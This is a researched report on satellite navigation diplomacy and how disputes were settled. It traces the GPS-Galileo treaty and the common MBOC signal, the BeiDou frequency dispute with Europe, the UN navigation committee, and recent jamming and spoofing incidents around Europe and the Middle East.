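The treaty's definitions of compatibility and interoperability are close to those that navigation providers adopted in 2008. The treaty sets no numerical limit on interference, and the 0.1-decibel ceiling comes from Hein's account. The treaty refers to separate technical documents for the assumptions and methods. It requires compatibility, but the parties promise interoperability only "to the greatest extent possible" and only for non-military users.

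The parties made two commitments that help receivers use both systems together. They agreed to base their maps of the Earth on the same international reference as closely as they could, so that a pair of coordinates would refer to the same place in both systems. They also agreed to broadcast the difference between GPS time and Galileo time. Without that broadcast, a receiver that mixes satellites from both systems needs five satellites to solve for its three coordinates, its own clock error and the difference between the two system clocks. With the broadcast, it can use any four satellites from the two systems.

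The treaty set up four working groups, on compatibility and interoperability, trade, the next generation of civil systems, and security. It also requires a party that wants a new signal design to notify the other in writing. The other party then has three months to object, and may do so only because of radio interference or national security, not simply because the change would help a competitor. If it objects, the two sides consult and test the new design against the agreed criteria. The treaty provides for no court or arbitrator, so the parties can settle disputes under it only through consultation.

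The trade provisions addressed American fears about market access. Each side must publish enough information about its open signals for anyone to make receivers, and must license the technology for encrypted commercial signals to the other side's manufacturers without discrimination. The parties also affirmed that they would not discriminate in trade in navigation goods and services. Each side must consult the other before requiring aircraft in its airspace to use its own system, as the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*, an American government summary, explains. AIN overstated this commitment when it reported that neither side would impose such a requirement. The PRS is exempt from most of the trade rules.

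The treaty does little to restrain military use. It does not cover the provision of military services, apart from its rules on interference and security. The systems need not stay compatible "locally to areas of military operations", and the parties say they intend to prevent hostile use of navigation services while preserving them elsewhere. *U.S.-EU Summit* (2004), a US Department of State fact sheet issued at the signing, says that Galileo would not harm the "navigation warfare capabilities" of American and NATO forces. The treaty therefore made it easier for each side to jam civil signals in a war without losing its own encrypted service.

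The common signal limits how much independence Europe gained. It lets users switch to one system if the other breaks down or its owner shuts it off for security reasons, and Heinz Hilbrecht, a Commission official, told reporters that they would not notice the change. But it offers little protection against jamming, because one jammer can block both systems on the shared frequency at once.

Outsiders can check part of the agreement by measuring the broadcast signals, but the criteria for what counts as a threat to national security are in three classified documents. Only the United States and member states that had security agreements with it received full access. The Commission had led the negotiations for Europe, but its officials could initially see or be told the contents of only one document, and only if they had a national security clearance. Access to the other two was subject to further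 security rules.

The treaty applied provisionally from 1 November 2008, according to the European Commission (2011), and entered into force on 12 December 2011, seven and a half years after it was signed (United Nations, *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS*). The engineers had agreed on an improved civil signal before the treaty began to apply provisionally.

### A better common signal

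The Europeans had accepted BOC(1,1) reluctantly, and the treaty committed both sides to work on improving it. The result was MBOC, or multiplexed binary offset carrier. Hein, Avila-Rodriguez and colleagues, in *MBOC*, a joint paper by European and American engineers, define it by its spectrum, meaning how its power is distributed over frequencies:

*G(f) = 10/11 × G₍BOC(1,1)₎(f) + 1/11 × G₍BOC(6,1)₎(f)*

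Ten elevenths of the signal's power has the spectrum of BOC(1,1) and one eleventh has that of BOC(6,1), whose main bands lie between 5.1 and 7.2 megahertz from the centre. The additional power far from the centre lets a receiver time the signal more precisely and distinguish it better from reflections. Hein puts the typical tracking error at about 6 centimetres, compared with 10 for BOC(1,1) under the same conditions, and says reflections cause 30 to 40% less error. A simple receiver can ignore the BOC(6,1) part and still use more than 90% of the power.

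The BOC(6,1) bands fall just inside the inner edge of the M-code. This is probably part of why the designers gave them so little power, since any improvement had to meet the treaty's security criteria. The engineers also considered several alternatives, including replacing BOC(6,1) with BOC(4,1), which would have avoided the M-code's main bands but offered less room for improvement.

The agreement fixes the spectrum but lets each side choose its own waveform, the sequence of signal values a satellite transmits. GPS and Galileo both divide the civil signal into a data component, which carries information such as the satellite's position, and a pilot component, which carries no message and helps the receiver track the signal. GPS puts three-quarters of the power in the pilot. Of every 33 code elements, or chips, in the pilot, it transmits four as BOC(6,1), in positions 1, 5, 7 and 30, and the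 other 29 as BOC(1,1). The data component is all BOC(1,1). BOC(6,1) therefore has *3/4 × 4/33 = 1/11* of the total power, as the agreement requires.

Galileo divides its power equally between the two components and adds BOC(6,1) to BOC(1,1) throughout both. BOC(6,1) has one eleventh of the power in each component, so its share of the total power is *1/2 × 1/11 + 1/2 × 1/11 = 1/11*. A receiver can use both the Galileo and GPS signals, although their waveforms differ. China later developed a third waveform with the same spectrum.

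According to Hein, his team and engineers from the French space agency wrote a program to test combinations of BOC signals. It ran for more than a day before producing MBOC. With the Commission's permission, he then invited the American engineers to his institute in Munich for what he calls a "non-meeting". No Commission officials attended, and nobody took official minutes. The participants had set aside a week, but Hein says the Americans accepted the design after the first day.

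The date of the Munich meeting is uncertain. Hein places it in 2005, and a photograph caption in his article gives the month as May. Ávila Rodríguez, who also attended, gives 9 March 2005. But he also reports that Task Force members were still presenting a different design in September 2005, and that the engineers studied BOC(4,1) shortly before they selected BOC(6,1). Either the meeting took place later than both men recall, or it settled less than Hein's account suggests. The dates of the formal steps are clearer. The joint working group recommended MBOC in March 2006, and the two governments announced on 26 July 2007 that they would adopt it, as DefenceTalk (2007) reported.

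Informality let engineers discuss designs without committing their governments. They already had an agreed method for calculating interference, and a better civil signal could benefit both sides without weakening anyone's military signal. Hein is describing his own team's success and may overstate how easily the Americans agreed, but the signal did become the common standard.

### The patent dispute

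Two British engineers on the Task Force had filed patents covering the MBOC design, naming the British defence secretary as owner. A British company then asked receiver manufacturers in Europe and the United States for royalties. Manufacturers hesitated to build products for a signal that might require royalties of an unknown amount, and some in the industry warned that the two systems might have to go back to BOC(1,1). UN-SPIDER's *GNSS* (2013) also called the patents a possible threat to the agreement on a common signal.

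On 17 January 2013 the UK and US governments announced that the UK would place its patents on GPS civil signal designs in the public domain and never assert rights over those signals. The settlement did not cover the European variants, even though Britain was an EU member and was helping to pay for Galileo (Inside GNSS, *UK/US Deal on GPS Signal Patent Omits Galileo Version*). Britain and the EU settled that part later (Inside GNSS, *EU, UK Resolve Galileo Signal Patent Dispute*).

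The 2004 treaty had not changed intellectual property rights, and no one had taken minutes at the informal meeting, which left a poor record of who had invented what. Hein's group and the French space agency also patented Galileo's waveform, but they transferred the patent to the Commission. The dispute delayed investment in the standard, even though every government involved supported it.

### GIOVE-A and the frequency deadline

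An agreement with the United States would have been of little use if Europe had lost its claim to the frequencies. A state that plans a satellite system files a notice with the ITU, which gives it priority over later applicants. To prevent states from reserving spectrum they never use, the ITU cancels a claim if the state does not start using the frequencies by a deadline. Galileo had seven years, and its most important filings were due to expire in 2006.

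The first operational satellites would not be ready in time, so Europe ordered a simpler one, GIOVE-A, from the British company Surrey Satellite Technology. Its main purpose was to transmit in the Galileo bands before the deadline. It launched from Baikonur in Kazakhstan on 28 December 2005 and began transmitting on 12 January 2006. If it had failed, Europe could have lost its priority and might have had to redesign its signals around those of other systems. GIOVE-A transmitted until July 2012 and also supplied measurements for signal design. A second test satellite, GIOVE-B, followed in April 2008 and carried an atomic clock more stable than any flown before.

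Under the ITU rule, a government planning a satellite constellation must eventually launch a satellite to keep its frequency. A single modest satellite can be enough, even if the full constellation is still years away.

### Britain and the encrypted service

Britain helped to pay for Galileo, supplied the satellite that secured its frequencies and contributed to the design of its signals. But when it decided to leave the EU, it had no secure right to the most sensitive part of the system, the Public Regulated Service (PRS). EU rules reserve the development and security of the PRS for member states, and allow other countries to use it only under special agreements. In 2018 the EU said that British companies could no longer work on the sensitive parts of Galileo after Brexit. It was willing to discuss British use of the PRS signal, but not a continued role in designing and protecting it.

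The British government did not want its armed forces to rely on a signal whose security it could not check itself. It gave up its bid for full access in late 2018 and said it would not use Galileo for defence or critical infrastructure. It had budgeted £92 million to study a British satellite navigation system, but cancelled that project in September 2020. Britain stopped participating in Galileo at the end of that year, though British phones still receive the open signals.

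Britain's position resembled the one Galileo was meant to end for Europe. It could use a free civilian service but had no say in running it, and its forces still relied on an ally's encrypted GPS signals. A system shared by a group of states makes each member independent of outsiders only while it stays in the group.

### Technical progress as bargaining power

On one reading of the Galileo negotiations, Europe's bargaining power came from its technical progress. Appeals to alliance and pressure through defence ministries achieved little, on this view, and serious negotiation began only when the United States accepted that Galileo would exist with or without its approval. The order of events is consistent with this: the United States argued against the project while it could still hope to prevent it, and turned to negotiating compatibility after European ministers had approved Galileo's development.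 American engineers later found a European design persuasive enough to change the planned GPS civil signal.

The United States nevertheless obtained its main military demand, and Europe changed both its open and its encrypted signals to satisfy it. When Europe signed in 2004, it had no satellite in orbit, but it had committed development funding, a detailed signal plan and engineers able to challenge American calculations. These made the project credible, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the political decision to go ahead.

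The risk of interference gave Europe another kind of leverage. An uncoordinated Galileo could have complicated American military operations, so the United States had a reason to negotiate regardless of the European system's quality. Britain had no such leverage in 2018, because its proposed system was only a study and the EU could refuse British demands without harming its own signals.

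## BeiDou: a rival's system and the dispute over frequencies

Europe brought China into Galileo in 2003, before settling its own dispute with the United States. The partnership failed within a few years. China completed its own global system, BeiDou, and clashed with Europe over frequencies for encrypted signals. China and the United States also agreed that their newest civil signals work well together. BeiDou is the navigation case closest to the rivalry over AI, because the United States and China are the leading competitors in both fields.

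### China's part in Galileo

European governments authorised the cooperation agreement days before an EU-China summit in October 2003. Loyola de Palacio, the transport commissioner, called it a sign of worldwide confidence in the project, according to Times Higher Education's *GALILEO* (2003). The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) lists what the EU wanted from such agreements, including lower political risk, access to foreign markets, sites for ground stations and acceptance of Galileo as an international standard.

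An early account, *EU-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*, put China's contribution at at least €230 million. China eventually committed €200 million, €70 million for development and €130 million for deployment, according to a 2005 notice in Times Higher Education. FlightGlobal reports that the first €70 million included a €5 million entrance fee, and that China's National Remote Sensing Centre was to choose Chinese institutes and companies to do the work. Most of the €70 million would therefore have gone to Chinese industry, and China probably gave Europe far less than €200 million.

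The Centre joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed Galileo's development, in October 2004. But the EU closed it at the end of 2006 and gave its work to a new Supervisory Authority, which would own Galileo and oversee at least part of the Public Regulated Service (PRS). European officials wanted a relationship with China, but one told the trade newspaper SpaceNews that "we cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority". Officials also closed the PRS to all governments outside Europe.

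By 2007 China had no part in major decisions about Galileo. Gongling Sun, who represented a Chinese state space company in Europe, described the episode as "we were invited, and then we were uninvited." Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* attributes China's exclusion to security concerns and to the collapse of Galileo's public-private financing. The auditors add that relations with Israel, the other outside member, suffered in the same reorganisation, so distrust of China can't be the whole explanation.

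### From a regional system to global service

China began BeiDou long before its exclusion from Galileo. *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, dates the programme to 1994, which was before both the Taiwan Strait crisis and the Galileo agreement. It dates the Chinese military's worry about depending on a foreign system to at least the mid-1980s. The exclusion from Galileo may have sped up the work, as the American analyst Eric Hagt argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009).

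Wilson gives three motives for China to build BeiDou: ending its military's reliance on GPS, developing an industry, and gaining prestige. The industrial motive grew after 2000, when the United States stopped degrading the civil GPS signal and the size of the market became clear. China spent about $2.6 billion on BeiDou from 1994 to 2012 and planned to spend another $6.4–8 billion by 2020.

China built BeiDou in stages. The first satellites went up in 2000, according to BGR's *China's Advanced GPS Alternative Isn't Just For Navigation*, and provided a regional service from fixed positions above the equator. In April 2007 China launched the first BeiDou satellite to use medium orbits, as GPS and Galileo do, partly to secure its frequency claim. By October 2012 it had 11 working satellites and was completing a service for the Asia-Pacific region. BeiDou reached global coverage in 2020.

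Unlike GPS, BeiDou also lets users with suitable equipment send messages of up to 120 characters through its satellites. Chinese fishing boats use this service to raise alarms. Wilson considers this relevant to the disputes in the South China Sea, where fishermen also serve in a maritime militia.

### Why the overlap with the PRS mattered

China planned to put BeiDou's encrypted signal, which it called the Authorized Service, on frequencies that Europe had chosen for the PRS. SpaceNews consistently describes the Chinese signal as a government signal, and China discusses the problem in its own presentations as one of authorised signals, although The Christian Science Monitor describes the signal as publicly available.

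Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or imitating a signal, but a jammer's noise still affects every receiver in the band. European forces therefore could not jam BeiDou's encrypted signal without losing the PRS in the same area, and Chinese forces would face the same problem if they jammed the PRS.

Europe was now in the position the United States had been in before 2004. According to SpaceNews, some of Galileo's European supporters had wanted the PRS to overlap the American M-code, which somewhat supports the American suspicion that the earlier overlap was deliberate. A European official told SpaceNews that China had also spoken of using some of the M-code's frequencies.

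Hagt wondered whether China was taking revenge for its exclusion from Galileo. No Chinese official has confirmed this on record, and revenge on Europe would not explain an overlap with the American signal. Shen Dingli, a security expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a simpler reason, telling The Christian Science Monitor that China would not trade away a frequency with "unique military advantages". China's official explanation was a shortage of spectrum. *Views on Compatibility and Interoperability* (2009), a presentation by the China Satellite Navigation Project Center to the UN committee on navigation systems, described sharing frequencies between systems as feasible and separating authorised signals as "very difficult". The shortage was real, since Europe had faced it too, but it was also a convenient explanation for China, which gained military protection from the overlap.

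The two sides even disagreed about what compatibility meant. China's definition covered only interference that affects navigation performance. The European Commission's *European GNSS Compatibility and Interoperability*, a presentation to the same committee, added that a system must not harm national security, and concluded that the PRS needed to be separate from all other signals. The two systems were therefore compatible only under China's definition.

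### Why Europe could not make China move

ITU priority protects earlier filers only against harmful interference. Europe had transmitted from medium orbit before China did, and European GNSS Programmes' *Galileo's View on Compatibility* quoted the ITU's rules protecting earlier users. But that priority did little to help Europe against China, because the two systems' encrypted signals could operate normally in the same band. China had also met its own deadline, so the rules allowed it to go ahead without European consent. An ITU official told SpaceNews that the organisation could host talks but had no mandate to settle the dispute.

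Delay also favored China. In March 2009, after two years of talks, a Chinese science official said the two sides had made "no concrete progress", partly because China's engineers were too busy building BeiDou to negotiate much. SpaceNews reported that China planned ten launches in the next 20 months, while Europe had not yet chosen a contractor for most of its satellites.

Europe's other options were poor. It planned to order its satellites in batches, so it could move the PRS on the later ones, but an American official warned that moving the signal would almost certainly reopen the 2004 agreement with the United States. It could raise the power of the PRS, but one industry official expected China to do the same. It could also offer China compensation, as Shen suggested.

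European officials saw a more general problem in this. Suppose the owner of system A has separate agreements with the owners of B and C, who then find they cannot agree with each other without changing the signals those agreements depend on. All three owners may have to renegotiate everything together. Each additional system makes such conflicts more likely, so duplication made it harder to agree on signals, though it did not prevent the systems from operating.

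In September 2012 the EU and China agreed to discuss the overlap in Paris that December, under the ITU framework. By then BeiDou had 11 satellites in orbit and Galileo had two, and officials doubted that either side could still change much. The outcome of the Paris meeting is unclear. Both systems went into service anyway, which was possible because the overlap matters only when one side wants to jam the other.

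### The case for sharing open frequencies

Europe opposed overlap with the PRS, but both Europe and China wanted their open signals to overlap. In its 2009 presentation, China called a common frequency and spectrum important for interoperability and already listed a future open signal, B1C, at 1575.42 megahertz, the centre frequency of the GPS and Galileo open signals.

When systems share frequencies, a receiver tracking one satellite picks up all the other signals as noise. In a European Commission example, four global systems use the common spectrum, three at the same maximum power and BeiDou at four times as much. The total noise is about seven times the receiver's own thermal noise, and BeiDou's signals cause roughly 60% of it. Without them, the total would be less than three times the thermal noise. The Commission proposed that providers agree on a ceiling. Unlike the separation of encrypted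 signals, such a limit would benefit everyone who uses open signals, including people in China.

### China's own version of the common signal

The MBOC agreement between the United States and Europe fixed a spectrum but left the choice of waveform open. China was not a party to the agreement but used the same freedom, and researchers at Tsinghua University published their waveform, QMBOC, in 2010.

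All three waveforms combine a main BOC(1,1) part, *x*, with a weaker BOC(6,1) part, *y*. Galileo adds the two directly, with strengths *a* and *b*. The power of the sum is *(ax + by)² = a²x² + b²y² + 2abxy*, and the last term would distort the spectrum. To cancel it, Galileo transmits *ax + by* in one component of the signal and *ax − by* in the other. GPS avoids the problem by sending the two parts at different times.

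QMBOC sends both parts at once on two versions of the carrier wave, a quarter of a cycle apart: *ax·cos(ωt) + by·sin(ωt)*, where *ω* sets the carrier's frequency. The two versions do not mix, so the powers of the two parts add. The designers could therefore match the common spectrum by giving BOC(6,1) one eleventh of the signal's total power.

China had both technical and legal reasons for this choice. The British patents on MBOC were still in dispute in 2010, and Chinese documents quoted by Inside GNSS describe QMBOC as performing as well as the other two waveforms while "avoiding MBOC patent risk". QMBOC also gave China its own intellectual property. China could therefore adopt a rival's standard without paying for it or appearing to copy it.

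### The joint statement of 2017

American and Chinese system operators began discussing frequencies in 2007 and finished in 2010, according to the official American page *U.S. Cooperation Efforts*. In May 2014 the two governments opened a regular dialogue on civil navigation, whose agenda included signal compatibility, spectrum protection and interference detection (*Joint Statement U.S.–China Civil Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Cooperation*).

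On 4 December 2017 Ran Chengqi of the China Satellite Navigation Office and David Turner of the US State Department signed the *Joint Statement on Civil Signal Compatibility and Interoperability*. It records the findings that GPS and BeiDou are compatible under the ITU's framework and that their new open signals, L1C on GPS and B1C on BeiDou, are interoperable without a significant increase in receiver cost or complexity.

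In the statement, the two governments commit only to continuing consultations. Unlike the 2004 treaty on GPS and Galileo, it has no rules on new signal designs or trade, and neither government promises to keep its signal on the air. It does not cover encrypted signals, military use or jamming. The title of the Inside GNSS article *U.S. and China Satellite Cooperation Designed to Provide Better Protection* therefore overstates what was agreed, though the article's account of better service is fair.

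### Warnings in Washington

American concern about BeiDou's military use continued throughout these talks. Wilson judged it almost certain that China was equipping its missiles to use both GPS and BeiDou. This would let China keep its weapons accurate if the United States denied it GPS, and attack American access to GPS without losing its own navigation. *To Be More Precise*, a study by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, warns that BeiDou will support precision strikes and reduce American influence. The study also describes BeiDou as a source of legitimacy for the Communist Party, according to The Washington Times (2024).

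The Belfer Center's *China's BeiDou* warns that states relying on BeiDou may become more vulnerable to the Chinese government. Europeans, Indians and the Chinese had made the same argument about GPS.

Fears that BeiDou could track ordinary phones have less support. In 2016 Taiwan's science ministry warned that Chinese chips, or the signal itself, might carry malware. Engineers at the American chip company Qualcomm and the Dutch navigation company TomTom told Wilson they knew of no feasible way to infect a phone through a navigation signal. Both companies had products to sell, but their main point is easy to check, since a receiver with no transmitter cannot report its location. BeiDou's messaging service does transmit, and GPS World notes that it can reveal a user's location, but it needs special chips that few consumer devices contain. A phone from an untrustworthy manufacturer could carry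 malware whichever satellites it uses.

### American rules on foreign signals

Congress distrusted BeiDou and GLONASS. In the defence authorisation act for 2017, it temporarily barred the American military from using either system unless the secretary of defense granted a waiver, and it ordered a study of the risks.

A separate US rule, which hardly anyone obeyed, required civilians and companies to get regulatory approval to receive foreign navigation signals. The EU asked for approval for Galileo in 2012 and was still waiting five years later, according to *China, US Cooperate on SatNav* (2017) by the RNT Foundation, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS. Manufacturers had meanwhile been selling phones that used Russian, Chinese and European signals, so many Americans were technically breaking the law. The United States had not authorised its citizens to receive BeiDou's new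 signal, even though it had just declared the signal interoperable with GPS.

In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, approved Galileo's signals in two bands, E1 and E5, but not in a third, E6. An American official later explained in another *Brussels View* column in Inside GNSS that the United States has not allocated E6 to satellite navigation and has no GPS signal there, so it cannot protect people who rely on that band. The 2018 decision did not cover BeiDou or GLONASS, and it is unclear whether the FCC changed their status in 2025 or 2026.

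### Who gained, and whether good relations were necessary

A second constellation gave users a backup and better accuracy. Studies from the GPS-Galileo talks estimated that it improves accuracy by 25 to 40% in difficult places such as city streets. Chip makers could sell one product everywhere, and adding a constellation took a year or two of software work but little extra hardware. Qualcomm supplied the chip for the first phone to use both GPS and BeiDou, in 2013. American companies held 31% of the market for navigation products and services in 2012, against 7% for Chinese companies, so they had much to gain from signals that worked together.

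China gained users and international standing with BeiDou. GPS World reports an estimate of 1.1 billion BeiDou users. In 2014 the UN's shipping agency approved a BeiDou receiver for the first time, and China signed subsidised deals to promote the system in Thailand, Pakistan, Laos and Brunei. But China did not fully open its own market. It required BeiDou receivers on 80% of buses and trucks in nine provinces, gave Chinese companies early access to technical specifications and kept Qualcomm off its standards committee.

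This cooperation did not require good relations between Washington and Beijing. Congress restricted foreign ground stations in 2013 and military use of BeiDou in the 2017 act, while the civil talks continued. Neither side had to trust the other, because engineers could calculate the effects of published signal designs and then measure the real signals. Europe began with much warmer relations with China but failed for years to resolve a dispute about encrypted signals, in which one side's gain was the other's loss.

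The two governments had to be on good enough terms for their officials to meet, but the 2017 statement may have changed little in practice. Phones already combined GPS and BeiDou before the dialogue began, and China had chosen the common frequency by 2009. Once a signal's design is public, another country can adopt it without asking, and manufacturers can build receivers for both systems before any diplomatic agreement.

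## The UN committee on navigation systems, and the jamming it does not prevent

The United States, Europe and China settled questions about their signals in two-party talks. This gets harder as systems multiply, because *n* owners form *n(n − 1)/2* pairs. The four global systems form six pairs, and adding India and Japan brings the total to fifteen. A UN committee took ideas from the two-party talks and made them common practice among all six owners. The practice has survived wars and sanctions, but over the same years deliberate jamming became routine in several parts of the world.

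### The committee and its Providers' Forum

The International Committee on Global Navigation Satellite Systems (ICG) dates from 2005. Asian Surveying & Mapping reported that participants at an early meeting agreed to cooperate as far as possible on keeping their radio frequencies compatible. The owners of the systems then formed an inner group, the Providers' Forum, which first met in India on 4 September 2007. The forum's members are the United States, Russia, the European Union, China, India and Japan.

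UNOOSA (2025), a compilation of committee records by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, shows that the six providers adopted definitions of compatibility and interoperability in 2007 and revised them a year later. They also agreed that each provider should publish enough about its open signals for any manufacturer to build a receiver, and should try to monitor those signals and tell users how well they perform. In 2009 the full committee asked every provider to publish the minimum performance it offers. The members began writing guidelines for such performance standards in 2012 and finished in 2018.

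The committee's recommendations "do not create legal obligations", and each member decides whether to act on them. Under its terms, the Forum is not a policymaking body. Members pay their own expenses, and the UN office provides the secretariat.

The ICG has 15 members and 22 participating organisations, according to a presentation for the UN office (Gadimova, 2026). They meet at least once a year and decide everything by consensus, so each member has a veto, even over who may join. South Korea applied in December 2019 and was admitted two years later. Pakistan was still waiting in October 2025. According to the ICG's *Summary of the Thirty-Second Meeting of the Providers’ Forum*, India complained that Pakistan had not answered India's technical questions and had shown objectionable depictions of Indian territory. China backed Pakistan, and both China and India warned against politicising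 a technical forum.

Working groups handle most of the committee's work between meetings. Russia and the United States lead the group on signals, which also deals with interference. China, India and the European Space Agency lead the group on performance. All six providers attended the October 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea, more than three years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. ICG's *Provisional Agenda* for the signals group lists an American and a Chinese expert as joint presenters of the report on interference.

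### What the providers do for one another

The members cooperate most easily against a threat from outside the group. In 2011 an American company, LightSquared, wanted to run a mobile network on frequencies next to the main GPS band. Japan sent its concerns to the American regulator, and China warned the Forum that more such conflicts would follow. American engineers later tested 80 receivers against a limit of a one-decibel fall in the signal-to-noise ratio, or about 21%. They calculated that high-precision receivers more than 10 kilometres from a transmitter could exceed that limit, and that those within one kilometre could lose every satellite.

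Providers also use the Forum to explain their own faults. In January 2016 a software error put wrong time information into GPS signals. The United States told the other providers what had happened and how it had changed the software, and pointed out that the same kind of error could affect their systems.

A provider would find it hard to hide poor service because other providers check it, although no treaty binds all four owners to these checks. China runs monitoring stations that measure all four global systems, and it reports the results to the Forum every year. According to UNOOSA, Russia compared the systems' coordinates with the international reference and found in 2024 that the American, Chinese and European ones agreed to within about 5 centimetres and its own to within about 10.

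### Receiver makers and aviation standards

Receiver manufacturers combined the signals from the different systems, in some cases before diplomats had reached any agreement. The committee's role was to ask manufacturers what they needed, at workshops in China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Its timing experts concluded in 2022 that ordinary receivers on the ground did not need a new common timescale, because the remaining differences between the systems' broadcast times were too small to matter.

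Aviation accepts new systems more slowly, because it needs a guaranteed limit on how often a signal may be wrong as well as a description of the signal. ICAO sets technical standards for navigation signals in an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The standards have covered GPS and GLONASS since 2001, but Galileo and BeiDou only since 2023. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, so the standards are more binding on states than anything the committee issues.

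In 2012 the United States and the EU asked the other providers for service commitments to support a method called advanced receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. With this method, an aircraft's receiver compares signals from several constellations and rejects satellites whose signals are inconsistent with the rest. To do this, the receiver needs figures from each provider on how often its satellites fail. Most airliners still navigate by GPS alone, although passengers' phones often use several constellations.

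### What redundancy gave users

If satellites' errors are independent, the error in a position falls roughly with the square root of the number of satellites in view. Doubling that number from 8 to 16 therefore cuts the error by about 29% (*1 − 1/√2*). This is consistent with the 25 to 40% gain that studies from the GPS and Galileo talks predicted for city streets.

The gain is larger for spacecraft in high orbits. Navigation satellites point their antennas at the Earth, so a spacecraft above them mostly receives signals that pass the planet's edge from satellites on the far side. In joint simulations by the committee's members, no single constellation gave such spacecraft enough coverage, but all of them together came very close to 100%.

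On 1 and 2 April 2014, the GLONASS satellites broadcast wrong information about their own orbits for about eleven hours because Russian controllers had uploaded faulty data. A receiver using GLONASS alone could not calculate a sensible position. A receiver that also used a second system could, provided its software noticed that the two systems disagreed and stopped using GLONASS. Some professional receivers reportedly worked badly until their owners switched GLONASS off.

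How well a receiver can do this depends on how many satellites and systems it can use. With two systems that do not broadcast the difference between their clocks, it needs five satellites to calculate a position, six to detect an inconsistency and seven to identify a single faulty satellite. If a whole constellation goes wrong, a receiver using two systems can detect the disagreement, but it usually needs a third system, or some other information about its position, to determine which system is wrong.

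Galileo failed in a less dangerous way. From 11 July 2019, a fault in its ground equipment stopped operators from updating the satellites' orbit and time data for almost a week. The satellites kept transmitting, but receivers detected that the data was out of date and ignored it. Phones kept working with GPS and the other systems, and few of their owners noticed. Europe had built Galileo to avoid depending on foreign systems, but during the outage its users relied on them and lost very little.

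### Jamming and spoofing

Redundancy protects much less against jamming, because the systems use the same or neighbouring frequencies. The signals are also extremely weak. A GPS signal reaches the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A transmitter of power *P* at distance *d* delivers about *P × (λ/4πd)²* to a simple antenna, where *λ* is the wavelength, about 19 centimetres. A one-watt jammer 10 kilometres away delivers about 2 × 10⁻¹² watts, more than 10,000 times the power of the satellite signal. Hills and buildings protect many users on the ground, but an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres is in line of sight of transmitters up to about 350 kilometres away.

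Spoofing is harder for a crew to notice than jamming, because the receiver still shows a position that can look normal.

Counts of these incidents vary widely. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that ICAO recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The first figure is a count of events and the second is a count of flights, and ICAO's total probably omits many unreported cases.

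In November 2026 interference was widespread around northern Europe:

- **Early November:** Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported jamming along NATO's eastern borders. It said that Russian equipment in Kaliningrad was jamming and spoofing signals, which affected the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones.
- **9 November:** Interference disrupted Dutch aviation. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) suspected a Russian ship.
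- **Later in the month:** Militarnyi's *GPS Jamming Linked to a Russian Ship Disrupted 140 Flights* (2026) described interference over the United Kingdom and the North Sea. The researchers behind the figure cautioned that their data could not reliably show who was responsible.
- **21 to 23 November:** Signals failed around Stockholm, Gotland, Tallinn and Helsinki. Swedish authorities called the disruption exceptional but had no proof against any state, according to ForUA's *Росія могла влаштувати GPS-блокаду в Балтійському регіоні, щоб залякати сусідів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

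The effects on individual flights were mostly manageable. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to abandon its approach to Kuopio in Finland and climb again, but landed on time from another direction.

Ships have fared worse in the Middle East. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and shipping analysts blamed false position data. In June, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, analysts counted nearly a thousand ships a day with disrupted signals in and around the Gulf. ICAO notes that many incidents have no connection with a conflict, according to an account of the agency's work reproduced in RNTF's *ICAO*.

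Outsiders can map interference quite well. Aircraft and ships continually broadcast their positions, and aircraft also report how reliable those positions are, so a cluster of bad reports shows where signals are failing. The committee has held workshops on using these broadcasts to detect interference. Finding the transmitter takes further measurements. Engineers have traced much of the Baltic interference to Russian territory, but a ship that has switched off its tracker can jam for a few hours and leave. Katola reports that an analyst suspected such a ship in the Stockholm case, while a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia.

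### What the rules forbid, and what happened when states broke them

States have formally agreed to avoid more than accidental interference. The ITU's constitution, which is a treaty, requires all stations, "whatever their purpose", to avoid harmful interference with other members' radio services. The ITU's Radio Regulations forbid false or misleading signals. But Article 48 of the constitution leaves members "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", which must follow the rules on interference only "so far as possible".

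The ITU's Radio Regulations Board hears complaints under these rules. Its decisions, collected in ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, show that it can do little when a government refuses to cooperate. After Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania complained about Russia, the Board found in July 2025 that Russia was interfering deliberately to protect its infrastructure, and said that a war between two countries could not justify endangering others. It "strongly urged" Russia to stop, and did so again in 2026, after the interference had spread to lower altitudes and to mobile phone networks. Latvia had received no reply to its reports, though Lithuania had obtained a meeting with Russia in March 2026.

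A complaint by Jordan and Egypt against Israel ended differently. Israel at first said it could find no source matching the interference they described. After the ITU brought the three governments together in July 2025, Israel promised to transmit only against an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. No new complaints had arrived by the Board's next meeting, and the Board considered the cases resolved.

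Israel accepted a limit on deliberate jamming but kept the right to jam. A similar limit would harm Russia's defence far more, because Ukrainian drones attack it regularly over long distances and a short burst of jamming would not stop them. Israel's neighbours had also asked it to reduce a side effect of the jamming, and it could do so without giving up its defence in an emergency.

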